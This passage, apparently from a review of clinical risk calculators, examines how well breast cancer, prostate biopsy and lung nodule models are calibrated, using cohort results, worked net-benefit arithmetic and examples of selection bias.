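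The error does little harm to each of these women, and the total harm comes mostly from how many of them there are. A threshold of 1.67% implies that it is worth flagging 59 women who will not get cancer to flag one who will, and among the wrongly flagged women the ratio is about 66 to one. With an E/O of 0.83, women with true risks between 1.67% and 2% instead fall below the threshold and miss out on extra scans.

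But errors are rarely so uniform. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 1% to 90,000 women and 3.5% to another 10,000, or 1,250 expected cancers in total. If 970 cancers occur in the first group and 280 in the second, the overall E/O is exactly 1. But the true risk in the second group is 2.8%, so 10,000 women qualify for preventive medication because of an error that the overall ratio does not reveal.

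Brantley and colleagues found that overestimation was common among women with predicted risks above 3%. The lowest predictions, however, can be too low. In *Evaluating mammographic density's contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model*, Mulder, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that combined a questionnaire, a polygenic score and mammographic density in three cohorts. Among women aged 50 and over, the overall E/O was 0.87 in two of the cohorts, but in the lowest tenth of predicted risk it was 0.51, 0.41 and 0.28 in the three cohorts. The women in that tenth therefore had about two to three and a half times as much cancer as predicted. These estimates rest on few cancers, and the women's risk was still low, but the underestimation matters for any plan to screen such women less often.

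Mulder and colleagues also projected that 18.4% of white American women aged 50 to 70 would be above the 3% threshold, and that this group would have 42.4% of future cancers. Both figures come from the model's predictions, so if the model shares the tendency to overestimate high risks, the true share of women above the threshold is lower than 18.4%.

### A calibrated score that misses most cancers

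*Breast cancer risk prediction with a modified BOADICEA model in Danish women* (Novitski, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a cohort of 49,494 blood donors, 367 of whom developed invasive breast cancer within five years. At the 1.67% threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 34% and a specificity of 92%. This means that about 125 of the roughly 4,000 women above the threshold developed cancer, as did about 240 of the roughly 45,000 below it.

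The model missed two-thirds of the cancers, but it passes both of Hoessly's tests for doing better than a blanket policy, because the cancer rate was about 3% among the women it flagged and 0.5% among the rest. Most of the missed cancers occurred in women whose risk was low given the model's inputs, so a perfectly calibrated score with the same inputs would have missed most of them too.

The study's AUC of 0.80 is much higher than those in the consortium, mostly because of the donors' wide age range. The cohort included women from 18 to 70, with a median age of 37, and almost any score that includes age will rank a 60-year-old above a 25-year-old. Among the 12,613 women aged 50 to 69, the age group Denmark invites to screening, the AUC was about 0.61.

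Novitski and colleagues conclude that the predictions were valid, although they were too low in most tenths of predicted risk. They suggest this was because breast cancer was slightly more common among the donors than in the Danish population, whose rates BOADICEA uses. They also cite Brier scores below 5% as a sign of reasonable calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and a score below 5% is very easy to achieve when the outcome is rare. For example, a model that gave every donor a five-year risk of zero would have scored about 0.7%.

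They also see support for screening low-risk women less, because the half of the donors with the lowest predictions had only 19 of the 367 cancers. But all 19 were in women under 50, and most of that half must also have been under 50 because the cohort was so young. Denmark does not invite women under 50 to screening, so there is little screening to cut.

British data suggest that BOADICEA can underestimate risk and still lead to the referral of a large share of women. Frost, Ficorella and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of NICE criteria with the BOADICEA multifactorial risk model*, studied 1,258 women under 50, weighted to represent the British population. The fullest version of the model had an E/O of 0.81 for ten-year risk. They then applied NICE's thresholds for specialist care, chiefly a lifetime risk of 17% or a 3% risk between the ages of 40 and 50. By the model's estimates, 26.5%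 of the women qualified for referral, and this group had up to 35% of the cancers that occurred within ten years. Under NICE's current rules for family doctors, which use family history alone, 1.4% of the women qualified, and they had 4.4% of the cancers.

Nearly all of BOADICEA's referrals came from the lifetime threshold, which ten years of follow-up cannot test. If the model also underestimates lifetime risk, recalibrating it would raise referrals above 26.5% of women. The 17% threshold might then need to be reconsidered, since the referred women already had only slightly more than their proportionate share of cancers.

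### Different models, different decisions

*Clinical concordance between the Gail and Tyrer–Cuzick breast cancer risk models* (Akalin, 2026) calculated lifetime risk with both models for 1,365 women at a Turkish screening clinic. Gail put 40 women (2.9%) at or above the 20% threshold for MRI, while Tyrer-Cuzick put 232 (17.0%) at or above it. Of those 232 women, 182 had a risk below 15% according to Gail. Breast density accounted for most of the disagreement. The two models gave nearly the same average risk for women without dense breasts, but Tyrer-Cuzick's average was 4.7 percentage points higher for women with dense breasts.

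Akalin had no data on who later developed cancer, so the study cannot show which model is better calibrated. But the two models cannot both be right, because the average lifetime risk was 11.2% with Gail and 14.8% with Tyrer-Cuzick. If Tyrer-Cuzick is correct on average, Gail's E/O is about 0.76, and if Gail is correct, Tyrer-Cuzick's is about 1.32. Both may be too high, since Akalin cites studies in which Gail overestimated risk in Spain and Italy, where breast cancer rates and family sizes resemble Turkey's.

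The gap was just as wide when researchers tested two models against outcomes in the same women. *Calibration and discrimination statistics for IBIS and BOADICEA 10-year risk scores* gives results for 697 women with a family history of breast cancer, of whom 116 developed it. Tyrer-Cuzick (IBIS) predicted 160 cases and BOADICEA 98, for expected-to-observed (E/O) ratios of 1.38 and 0.85, while their discrimination was nearly equal at 0.63 and 0.61. Clinics are especially likely to offer a risk assessment to a woman with a family history, and whether she is told to have more scans may depend on which model her clinic uses.

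The Gail model's calibration also varies between studies. Akalin cites a ten-year study of 18,856 women in which it underestimated risk (E/O 0.79), whereas it overestimated risk in Spain and Italy. A Cochrane review of women with a family history found the model well calibrated, according to HealthDay's *ASCO modest accuracy seen for existing breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026). The ASCO Post's *Cochrane Review Finds Current Breast Cancer Risk Models Have Limited Accuracy* reports that the reviewers nevertheless concluded that no model was accurate enough to fully support decisions based on personal risk.

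Two well-calibrated versions of one model can place the same woman in different risk categories. The older version of BOADICEA uses four categories of breast density that radiologists judge by eye, and Ficorella and colleagues added continuous measurements made by computer. The calibration slope changed only from 0.97 to 0.98, but with all risk factors included, 8% to 10% of women moved to a lower risk category and 14% to a higher one. The new version ranked women somewhat better, so many of these moves were probably corrections, but the need for them was not visible in the old version's calibration.

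Those slopes should also be read with some caution. Ficorella and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.98 to 0.99 for the slope of 0.98, from a test group with about 320 cancers, whereas Frost and colleagues, with 392 cancers, report an interval of 0.90 to 1.37 for a similar model. The Swedish team may have calculated the slope in a way that mainly reflects the average level of risk, which would make it weak evidence that the high and low predictions are correctly spread. The test group was also a random third of the cohort that supplied the new density estimates, so this was not a full external validation.

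### Ancestry and incidence rates

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from white women. In *Performance of different polygenic risk scores for breast cancer risk prediction*, Tanha, Law and colleagues (2026) studied a British cohort that included about 4,400 women of South Asian ancestry and 4,400 of African ancestry. They first predicted five-year risk from age and national cancer rates alone. The ratio of expected to observed cases (E/O) was 1.00 for women of European ancestry, but the predictions strongly overestimated risk in the other two groups. At a fixed threshold, such a model would send too many of these women for extra scans.

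Adding a polygenic score did not correct this, because the score adjusts a woman's risk relative to others in her group and leaves the group's average risk unchanged. PGS313, the 313-variant score that BOADICEA and Tyrer-Cuzick use, had an AUC of 0.58 in the South Asian group and 0.57 in the African group, compared with 0.64 in the European group. The two smaller groups had only 43 and 27 cancers, so both estimates are compatible with an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

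Relative risks from the polygenic scores matched the observed ones well in each group. But Tanha and colleagues had set the scale of each score using its average, spread and AUC in the same group of women, so the good match was partly a result of the method. A clinic would have to take those figures from elsewhere, and its predictions could be less accurate.

The obvious remedy is to start from the right incidence rate. *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models* describes how the model's developers did this for the United Kingdom by taking published ratios of cancer rates in each ethnic group to those in white people, rescaling them to the whole population, and multiplying the national rates by the result. The data were too sparse to separate South Asian from East Asian women, so the model uses the same rates for both groups. Brantley and colleagues also found that using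 race-specific rates improved calibration. Their analysis of differences between cohorts found no appreciable effect of race, but it included only 21 cohorts and could easily have missed an effect.

Leaving race out of a risk model can lead to under-treatment as well as over-treatment. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compared two versions of a model that predicts advanced cancer in women who attend screening. With race and ethnicity included, the E/O among women screened every year was 1.00 in both Asian and Black women. Without them, it was 1.28 in Asian women and 0.61 in Black women, so the model predicted only about three-fifths of the advanced cancers that Black women had. The British study found overprediction in women of African ancestry, although it counted all invasive cancers. A correction developed for one country and one outcome may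 therefore make another model worse.

### Scores computed from mammograms

Some newer programs estimate risk from the mammogram itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first of them, Clairity's Allix5, in May 2025. In its order, the FDA (2025) lists falsely high and falsely low scores as risks to health. It requires makers of such devices to show calibration across the whole range of risk and report it for important subgroups.

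The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives unusually detailed results for 77,511 mammograms from five American sites. The AUC was 0.70. Calibration in the top tenth of predicted risk looked excellent only when the analysis included 439 mammograms from women with "current cancers", meaning cancers confirmed within 90 days of a suspicious reading of the same mammogram. The table combines the published figures for each tenth.

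| Group | Predicted five-year risk | Observed | E/O |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mammograms, top tenth | 9.05% | 9.19% | 0.98 |
| Without current cancers, top tenth | 8.65% | 5.73% | 1.51 |
| Without current cancers, other nine tenths | 2.27% | 2.23% | 1.02 |
| Without current cancers, all women | 2.91% | 2.58% | 1.13 |

Some of the high scores came from tumours that were already visible. Doctors are supposed to use Allix5 only after the radiologist has read the mammogram, and a woman with a visible tumour needs a diagnosis rather than a risk forecast. The relevant results are therefore those that exclude current cancers. They show a serious overestimate in the top tenth, which is mostly hidden in the overall E/O of 1.13.

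The FDA argued that this overestimate might not affect care much, because the guideline thresholds are 1.7% or 3% and these women are above both anyway. It still required a warning that scores above 5% may be much too high. The argument is sound for those thresholds, but it would fail at the WISDOM trial's 6% threshold, because an average woman in the top tenth would qualify on her predicted risk but not on her true risk.

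The 1.7% threshold itself is a larger concern than miscalibration. The average prediction in the fourth decile was 1.68%, so about 60% or more of the mammograms would have put a woman above the threshold. Predictions in that range were fairly accurate, if anything slightly low, so if most women who have a mammogram should consider MRI, the reason is the guideline rather than miscalibration.

Calibration in subgroups was less certain. The FDA's test checked whether the errors were, on average, within tolerances set in advance. When current cancers were excluded, the score passed for women overall and for white women, but not for Black, Asian or Hispanic women, nor for any of the three age groups. Failing this test does not prove that a score is miscalibrated, since a small group may provide too little data. That explanation is less convincing for Black women, who contributed 28,761 mammograms,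 compared with 34,521 from white women.

Another program, which predicts ten-year risk, had an E/O of 0.99 in both a Swedish and a Minnesota cohort, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk*. This is a good result, but the Allix5 data show why it helps to see the top tenth separately.

Mirai, an academic program, shows one way to avoid the problem. Its developers trained it on about 210,000 mammograms from one Boston hospital, according to *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers used Mirai's scores, which are not scaled as probabilities, to choose women for a faster follow-up service. They ran Mirai on 114,229 earlier mammograms from their own area and set the cut-off to select the top tenth. This use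 only requires Mirai to rank women correctly. But the cut-off reflects how many women the service can handle, not whether a given woman's risk justifies the extra attention.

### Limits of the cohort evidence

Many developers do not publish the figures needed to judge calibration. *A systematic review of prediction models for risk of breast cancer* found 107 studies that developed a new model, but only eight reported a ratio of observed to expected cases. Converted to E/O, these ratios ranged from 0.91 to 1.19. The range was wider in Brantley and colleagues' consortium, perhaps because developers with good results are more likely to report them. Only 18 of the 107 studies reported an external validation.

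Many of the cohorts are also old. Women joined the consortium's cohorts between 1976 and 2015, and both screening and breast cancer rates have changed since the first women enrolled. Volunteers also differ from other women. Blood donors are healthier than average, yet the Danish donors had slightly more breast cancer than the population. In Tanha and colleagues' two Australian cohorts, E/O ratios based on national or state rates were 0.79 and 0.87. This may be because health-conscious volunteers attend screening more often and so have more cancers found, including some overdiagnosed ones. A model that seems to underestimate risk in volunteers may therefore be accurate for other women.

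Missing data also limit the study by Novitski and colleagues, which had breast density for only 9% of the donors, alcohol consumption for 31%, and no results for high-risk genes such as *BRCA1*. BOADICEA fills such gaps with population averages, which pulls predictions towards the middle. The predictions tested therefore varied less than they would in a clinic with complete data, and the study could have missed errors at the extremes. How researchers fill gaps can also change a model's measured accuracy. In *Threshold-Based Overlap of Breast Cancer High-Risk Classification*, the Gail model's AUC for invasive cancer in women under 50 of European ancestry was 0.493, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.627 when the researchers assumed that every missing answer belonged in the highest risk category.

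In most of the cohorts, the women never received their estimates, so researchers cannot count the scans or drugs that wrong estimates led to. It also means the estimates could not change the outcomes used to test them. Testing the models will get harder once doctors use them routinely. A woman who takes preventive medication because of a high score may avoid the cancer it predicted, which makes the score look too high. An extra MRI may find a cancer years earlier, which makes the score look too low.

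## Validation of prostate and lung calculators that decide on biopsy

Prostate and lung nodule calculators estimate the risk that a person has cancer now, so researchers can compare a prediction with a biopsy result within weeks, whereas the breast cancer cohorts took years. But researchers usually have results only for people whom doctors chose to biopsy, which can make a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated.

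### Two prostate calculators in the same 97 men

Grießner and colleagues tested two calculators on men who had an MRI scan and then a biopsy at a hospital in Salzburg between October 2023 and September 2025. Both calculators use age, PSA level, prostate volume, a rectal examination and the PI-RADS score, a five-step rating of how suspicious the MRI looks. The Alberts calculator is an online tool that adds the MRI findings to an older Rotterdam calculator. The Radtke calculator is a published formula:

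log-odds = −4.572 + 0.550 × ln(PSA) − 0.020 × volume + 0.034 × age + MRI term

The MRI term adds 1.198 to the log-odds for PI-RADS 3, 1.841 for PI-RADS 4 and 3.094 for PI-RADS 5, and a suspicious rectal examination adds 0.712. A fairly typical patient might be 65 years old, with a PSA of 7 ng/mL, a 45 mL prostate, a normal rectal examination and a PI-RADS score of 4. The calculator gives him log-odds of −0.35, or a 41% risk. In the group that Grießner and colleagues used to compare the calculators, 14 of the 56 men with PI-RADS 4 (25%) had clinically significant cancer.

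That group was 97 men who were having their first biopsy and whose details both calculators could accept. Of these men, 34 (35%) had significant cancer. The calculators ranked the men about equally well, with AUCs of 0.774 for Radtke and 0.768 for Alberts. But the average predicted risk was 48% with Radtke and 18% with Alberts. The E/O ratios, converted from the study's O/E ratios, are 1.38 for Radtke and 0.51 for Alberts.

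All the men had a biopsy, so the table counts a man as "spared" if his predicted risk was below the threshold.

| Threshold | Radtke: spared / cancers missed | Alberts: spared / cancers missed | Net benefit, Radtke | Net benefit, Alberts | Net benefit, biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 / 0 | 42 / 7 | 0.262 | 0.239 | 0.262 |
| 20% | 7 / 0 | 64 / 12 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| 30% | 25 / 4 | 78 / 20 | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.072 |

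The net benefits follow from the counts. At a threshold of 12%, 55 men have an Alberts score high enough for a biopsy. They include 27 of the 34 men with significant cancer, so the other 28 biopsies are needless:

net benefit = 27/97 − (28/97) × 0.12/0.88 = 0.278 − 0.039 = 0.239

At a 12% threshold, biopsying all 97 men gives a net benefit of 34/97 − (63/97) × 0.12/0.88 = 0.262, which is higher than the Alberts calculator's. The calculator fails Hoessly's test because 7 of the 42 men it spares from biopsy (17%) have significant cancer, and a clinic with a 12% threshold would want to biopsy a group with that risk. The Radtke calculator doesn't change who gets a biopsy, because every man's predicted risk is above 12%.

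At a threshold of 30%, the two calculators have nearly the same net benefit, although 72 men would have a biopsy with Radtke and only 19 with Alberts. The 53 extra biopsies find 16 more cancers and are needless for 37 men, or 2.3 needless biopsies per cancer. A 30% threshold implies that finding one cancer justifies 2.3 needless biopsies, so the benefit and harm of the extra biopsies almost cancel out. Radtke leads to too many biopsies and Alberts to too few, and by coincidence the losses are about equal. A clinic that looked only at net benefit might think it didn't matter which calculator it used.

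### What a reported risk of 12% means

The calibration-in-the-large was −0.657 for Radtke and 1.097 for Alberts. These are shifts in log-odds, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 0.52 for Radtke and 3.0 for Alberts. A 12% risk is odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136.

- With Radtke, the corrected odds are 0.136 × 0.52 = 0.071, a risk of about 7%.
- With Alberts, they are 0.136 × 3.0 = 0.41, a risk of about 29%.

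A man with a 7% risk might reasonably skip the biopsy, but few doctors would want a man with a 29% risk to skip it. The calculation assumes that the same shift applies at every level of risk, which is reasonable for Alberts because its calibration slope was 0.99. Radtke's slope was 1.22, so its lowest predictions may be even further above the true risk. The 7% is also a slight extrapolation, because no man in the group had a Radtke risk below 13%.

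By the same arithmetic, a true risk of 12% corresponds to a reading of about 21% on Radtke and 4% on Alberts. A clinic that used Radtke with a cut-off of 20% would have spared seven men a biopsy and missed no cancers. This is a fairly small gain over biopsying everyone, because few men in this group had a true risk under 12%. Miscalibration did more damage with Alberts, putting 42 men below the threshold.

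The size of these errors is uncertain because the sample included only 97 men and 34 cancers. Based on the confidence intervals for calibration-in-the-large, a reported 12% could correspond to a true risk of 4% to 10% with Radtke and 20% to 39% with Alberts. It is therefore fairly clear that Radtke overestimated risk and Alberts underestimated it. The evidence on net benefit is weaker. At the 12% threshold, the difference in net benefit between Alberts and biopsying everyone was −0.023, with an interval from −0.083 to 0.029, so Alberts might have been slightly better. Only Radtke at the 20% threshold differed clearly from biopsying everyone.

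Even that result depends on which patients were included. The Alberts website rejects values outside certain ranges, which excluded 50 of the hospital's 164 patients, 43 of them because of age. Among the 47 excluded men who were having a first biopsy, a Radtke threshold of 20% would have spared five men a biopsy and missed two cancers, which is worse than biopsying everyone.

### The men who had no biopsy

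The study could only include men whom doctors had already selected for biopsy, mostly because of a suspicious MRI. This selection may distort calibration, depending on the doctors' reasons for choosing these men.

Suppose a calculator correctly gives 100 men a 10% risk, so 10 of them have significant cancer. Their doctors biopsy 40 of them because of information the calculator does not use, such as a PSA level that has been rising for years, and these 40 include 7 of the 10 men with cancer. Researchers who studied only these 40 would miss the other three cancers. They would find cancer in 17.5% of the men they studied and conclude, with an E/O of 0.57, that the calculator underestimates risk.

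If doctors instead choose men by their PI-RADS score alone, this distortion does not arise, because the calculator already uses that score and predicts a higher risk for those men. Doctors probably do some of each. If so, both calculators' predictions look lower relative to the actual risk in the Salzburg figures than they would among all men who have an MRI. Among all those men, Radtke's calculator would overestimate risk by more than the study suggests, and Alberts's would underestimate it by less.

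A calculator is most useful for men who might safely avoid a biopsy, but the study had almost no data on those with a reassuring MRI. Of the 144 men having a first biopsy, two had a PI-RADS score of 1 and none had a score of 2.

The observed cancer rate also depends on how thoroughly doctors search. Every man in the Salzburg study had samples taken from the suspicious area and from the rest of the prostate. Grießner and colleagues could tell which samples contained cancer for 51 men, and 7 of these men had cancer only in the samples from outside the suspicious area. A hospital that sampled only the suspicious area would find fewer cancers, so the same predictions would look higher relative to the observed rate.

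### The Rotterdam calculator in a group with more cancer

The Alberts calculator underestimated risk even more in a larger study. *Comparative Validation and Performance of the Barcelona- and ERSPC-MRI Predictive Model* (Paesano, Catalá and colleagues, 2026) tested it under the name ERSPC-MRI on 540 men who had an MRI and a biopsy in Buenos Aires, Barcelona or Santiago in 2025. The study compared it with the Barcelona model, which uses the same inputs plus family history. Of the 540 men, 55.7% had significant cancer.

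The ERSPC-MRI model had a calibration-in-the-large of 2.14, so the true odds were about 8.5 times the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of nearly 50%. Half of the men who turned out to have significant cancer had a predicted risk of about 20% or less. The slope was 0.99, so the error was again mostly a uniform shift. One likely reason is that the website uses a version recalibrated in Norway for a population in which about 20% of men had significant cancer. The Barcelona model also underestimated risk, but by much less (calibration-in-the-large of 0.35).

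The Barcelona model did better than biopsying everyone at thresholds from 10% upwards, whereas the ERSPC-MRI model did so only above 56%. That figure is almost exactly the share of men with cancer, and at that threshold biopsying everyone is no better than biopsying no one. At any threshold a patient is likely to choose, a clinic with similar patients would have done at least as well by biopsying everyone as by using the ERSPC-MRI model. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in simulations, where underestimating risk did harm at thresholds below the event rate.

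Much of the gap between the models disappears if each has its own cut-off. Paesano and colleagues looked for the cut-offs at which each model would miss 5% of the significant cancers:

| Model | Cut-off | Men spared a biopsy | Significant cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 17% | 116 of 540 | 15 of 301 |
| ERSPC-MRI | 5% | 88 of 540 | 15 of 301 |

The difference of 28 men comes from how well the models rank patients by risk, because the Barcelona model also had a higher AUC (0.81 against 0.76). But a clinic could not have known in advance that 5% was the right cut-off for the ERSPC-MRI model. Of the men below that cut-off, 17% had significant cancer, even though a 5% threshold would seem very cautious to anyone who took the number literally.

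A single cut-off also did not suit all three cities. Significant cancer was present in 64% of the men in Barcelona and 42% of those in Santiago, and the 5% cut-off missed 1.7% of the cancers in Barcelona but 6.4% in Santiago. The Barcelona model had its best AUC in Barcelona (0.90), while in Santiago it ranked men no better than the other model (0.67 against 0.68). Juan Morote, one of the researchers, also helped to develop the Barcelona calculators, so an independent comparison would be useful. His involvement can't explain the Barcelona model's large advantage in calibration, but the mix of patients may explain part of it, because a model that gives higher risks will look better in a group where most men have cancer.

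### Lung nodule models outside their original setting

Doctors in the United States find about 1.6 million lung nodules a year, and about 5% are malignant, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026). The share is much lower among the tiny nodules found by screening and much higher among patients referred to a surgeon, so a model built in one of these settings can be badly wrong in another.

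*Pulmonary nodules* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known models. The Mayo model was developed from 629 patients, mostly from referral clinics, who each had a single nodule of 4 to 30 mm. It uses the patient's age, smoking history and any cancer outside the chest more than five years earlier, along with the nodule's diameter, whether it is in an upper lobe and whether its edges are spiky (spiculated). The Brock model, which the British Thoracic Society's guideline uses, was developed from lung cancer screening data. It uses age, sex, family history, emphysema, the number of nodules, and the size, type, location and edges of the nodule being assessed. *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* (2025) reports that the Brock data covered 1,871 current and former smokers with 7,008 nodules, and that 5.5% of these people had cancer.

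*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* (Long, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how the Brock inputs combine. For a 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer, the model predicts a 6% risk of malignancy if she has a single hazy 8 mm nodule with smooth edges in a lower lobe. If she instead has a partly solid, spiculated 13 mm nodule in an upper lobe, the predicted risk is 62%. For a 60-year-old man with the same 13 mm nodule but no emphysema or family history, it is 26%.

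*Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules* (González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues, 2020) applied the Mayo and Brock models to nodules from a German screening trial of heavy smokers. Both ranked the nodules well, with AUCs of 0.89 for Mayo and 0.94 for Brock. The table shows average predicted risks for nodules on the first scan.

| Nodule size | Nodules | Malignant | Mayo prediction | Brock prediction |
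|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 1,820 | 0.05% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 to under 8 mm | 868 | 0.7% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| 8 to 10 mm | 110 | 6.4% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Over 10 mm | 85 | 21.2% | 29.1% | 14.7% |
| All | 2,883 | 1.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% |

The Mayo model predicted about 6.5 times as many cancers as were observed. Two other models from clinics, one from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and one from Peking University, did even worse, with average predicted risks of 23% and 27%. The American College of Chest Physicians recommends further tests, such as a PET scan or biopsy, when the risk is above 5%. The Mayo model's average predicted risk for nodules under 5 mm was above that threshold, although only one of the 1,820 was malignant. Some of these nodules were smaller than any used to develop the model, so this is a harsh test.

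The Brock model was less well calibrated than its overall result suggests. It underestimated the risk of nodules measuring 8 mm or more. Of these 195 nodules, 25 were malignant, while its average predictions imply about 16, an E/O of 0.65. It slightly overestimated the risk of the small nodules, so the two errors largely cancelled in the overall result. The Mayo model's E/O for the same 195 nodules was about 1.5. The two models were therefore wrong by similar factors in opposite directions in the size range where doctors seriously consider a biopsy, though 25 cancers are too few to be sure. None of the models was well calibrated for nodules that first appeared on a later scan.

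The errors reverse in a referral clinic. *Evaluation of Lung Cancer Probability Models and Guideline Recommendations* (Pena, Kammer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,518 patients at two Nashville hospital systems, with nodules of 6 to 30 mm, 72% of which were cancer. The Mayo model had the highest AUC and the Peking model the lowest, but the Peking model's predictions matched the actual risks best, so a clinic that chose its model by AUC would have passed over the best-calibrated one.

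In *Is This Calculator Broken?*, an editorial about these results, Fernandes and Bade (2025) attribute the pattern to the patients used to build each model. About 53% of the Peking patients and 54% of the VA patients had cancer, compared with 23% for Mayo and 5.5% for Brock, and the Mayo and Brock models were poorly calibrated in Nashville. They recommend matching the model to the type of patient. They also suspect that another lung specialist had assessed many of these patients before referring them. If so, the referral itself was evidence of cancer, and none of the calculators included it.

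### The same Brock score in three groups

Under the British guideline, patients with a Brock score below 10% have a repeat scan instead of a PET-CT. Three studies make it possible to count the cancers among these patients.

*Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules* (2025) describes a screening programme in which 1,855 people had a solid nodule at least 8 mm across. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025) followed 301 patients at MD Anderson, a Texas cancer hospital, whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months. *Comparison of four models predicting the malignancy of pulmonary nodules* (2018) covers 242 nodules with a confirmed diagnosis at a Korean hospital.

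| Group | Brock score under 10% | Cancers among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening programme | about 1,380 | about 28 | 2% |
| Persistent nodules, Texas | 183 | 24 | 13% |
| Confirmed nodules, Korea | 29 | 16 | 55% |

The first row is an estimate from the study's sensitivity and predictive value. Waiting for another scan was clearly reasonable for people below the threshold in the screening programme, but in Korea more than half of the patients below it had cancer.

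Some of this underestimation is real, but much of it reflects how patients entered each study. Li and colleagues note that 50% to 80% of newly detected nodules disappear during follow-up. Suppose 100 people have nodules with a 5% risk of cancer when a doctor first sees them, and 60 of those nodules later disappear, all of them benign. The five cancers are then among the remaining 40 people, whose risk is 12.5%. The Brock model was designed for the first scan and has no input for persistence, so its estimate could be right at the first scan and far too low three months later. Whatever the cause, the estimate is too low for patients whose nodules persist.

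The Korean study included only confirmed nodules, and doctors seek confirmation mainly for nodules that worry them. *Evaluation of undiagnosed solitary lung nodules according to the probability of malignancy* (2014) calls this "work up bias". All of its own patients had a tissue diagnosis, and it warns that people with positive tests are more likely to have the procedure that provides one. A patient with a Brock score of 6% whose nodule stays the same for two years may never have a biopsy, and so may never enter such a study. The 55% therefore applies only to low-scoring patients whose nodules were diagnosed, and it greatly overstates the risk for low-scoring patients as a whole.

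### Why a series of cancers cannot measure calibration

Li and colleagues also looked back at 130 patients with lung cancer whose earlier scans had shown a persistent nodule. The Brock score had been under 10% in 51 of them (39%), which the researchers took as a sign that the model may underestimate risk.

However, this series cannot be used to assess calibration, which concerns how many people with a given score have cancer, because it includes only people with cancer. The 39% is the share of cancers that a 10% threshold would miss, so it measures sensitivity. A perfectly calibrated score can produce the same figure. For example, if 1,000 people have a true risk of 4%, 155 have a true risk of 40%, and the score gives exactly those numbers, the first group will have 40 cancers and the second will have 62. Then 39% of the cancers will be in people who scored under 10%.

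A badly miscalibrated score can produce the same 39%. If the first group had only 80 people, still with 40 cancers, their true risk would be 50%, but the score would put it at 4%. The share of cancers with low scores would not change, because the two cases differ only in the number of people without cancer.

The 301 patients whom Li and colleagues followed do provide this denominator. Of these, 183 had a predicted risk under 10%, so their scores implied at most about 18 cancers, and probably far fewer, but 24 occurred. This is much better evidence of underestimation than the 39%. Follow-up lasted a median of 19 months, so more cancers may have appeared later. In the same group, a third of the patients without a cancer diagnosis scored 10% or more, which Li and colleagues consider possible overestimation. This is harder to interpret, because 32% of all the patients who scored 10% or more did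 have cancer, and a calibrated score would also give many healthy people a risk of 15% or 20%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, tested a new prostate calculator at two outside hospitals. All 91 patients at one hospital had prostate cancer, as did 28 of the 29 at the other. Testing on these patients can show whether the calculator separates aggressive cancers from mild ones, but not whether its predictions would be right for men who have not yet had a biopsy, most of whom may have no cancer. Zhang and colleagues accordingly claim good calibration only for the hospital where they built the calculator.

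### Nodule scores generated by AI

Radiologists often disagree about a nodule's size and edges, and both strongly affect the Brock score. Long and colleagues tested qCT, a program that finds and measures the nodules itself and enters the results into the Brock formula, along with the patient's age, sex, family history and emphysema status. They used scans of 239 people with lung cancer and 239 with benign nodules from a large American screening trial. The AUC was 0.72 with the program's measurements and 0.76 with the radiologists', a difference that could be due to chance.

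| Threshold | Sensitivity / specificity, radiologists | Sensitivity / specificity, program |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% / 63% | 83% / 46% |
| 5% | 57% / 82% | 69% / 65% |
| 10% | 40% / 90% | 53% / 77% |

At each threshold the program caught more cancers and flagged more benign nodules, and Long and colleagues suggest that it might complement a doctor's judgement. But the extra sensitivity comes from higher scores, not better ranking, as with the ovarian tumour models trained on balanced data. Using the radiologists' measurements with a threshold of 5% catches more cancers than using the program at 10% (57% against 53%) and clears more benign nodules (82% against 77%).

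Half of the people in the study had cancer by design, so the study can't measure calibration directly, but the published averages allow an estimate for a group with a more realistic cancer rate. The mean score with the radiologists' measurements was 14.4% in people with cancer and 4.3% in the others, compared with 18.8% and 7.4% with the program's measurements. If 5% of people with nodules had cancer, roughly as in the group used to build the Brock model, the average score would be 4.8% with the radiologists' measurements, which is about right, and 8.0% with the program's, which is an E/O of 1.6.

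Among 1,000 such people, using the program at a 10% threshold would flag about 7 more cancers and 123 more benign nodules, or 18 false positives per extra cancer, twice what the threshold allows. One reason may be that the program found twice as many nodules as the radiologists had recorded, and each person's score was that of their most suspicious nodule. Nobody checked whether the additional nodules were real. The program also erred in the other direction, giving 15 people a score of zero, in some cases because it had classified every nodule as calcified and therefore harmless. Qure.ai, which makes the program, funded the study and employs three of its authors, though the results do not favour the product.

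Other programs estimate the risk directly from the image. In *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025) took a program trained on screening scans and tested it on nodules that doctors at a Dutch hospital had found by accident. It ranked the nodules by cancer risk about as well as the Brock model did, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.86. When the researchers compared only solid nodules of similar size, the program was clearly better (0.78 against 0.58), because the Brock model depends heavily on size.

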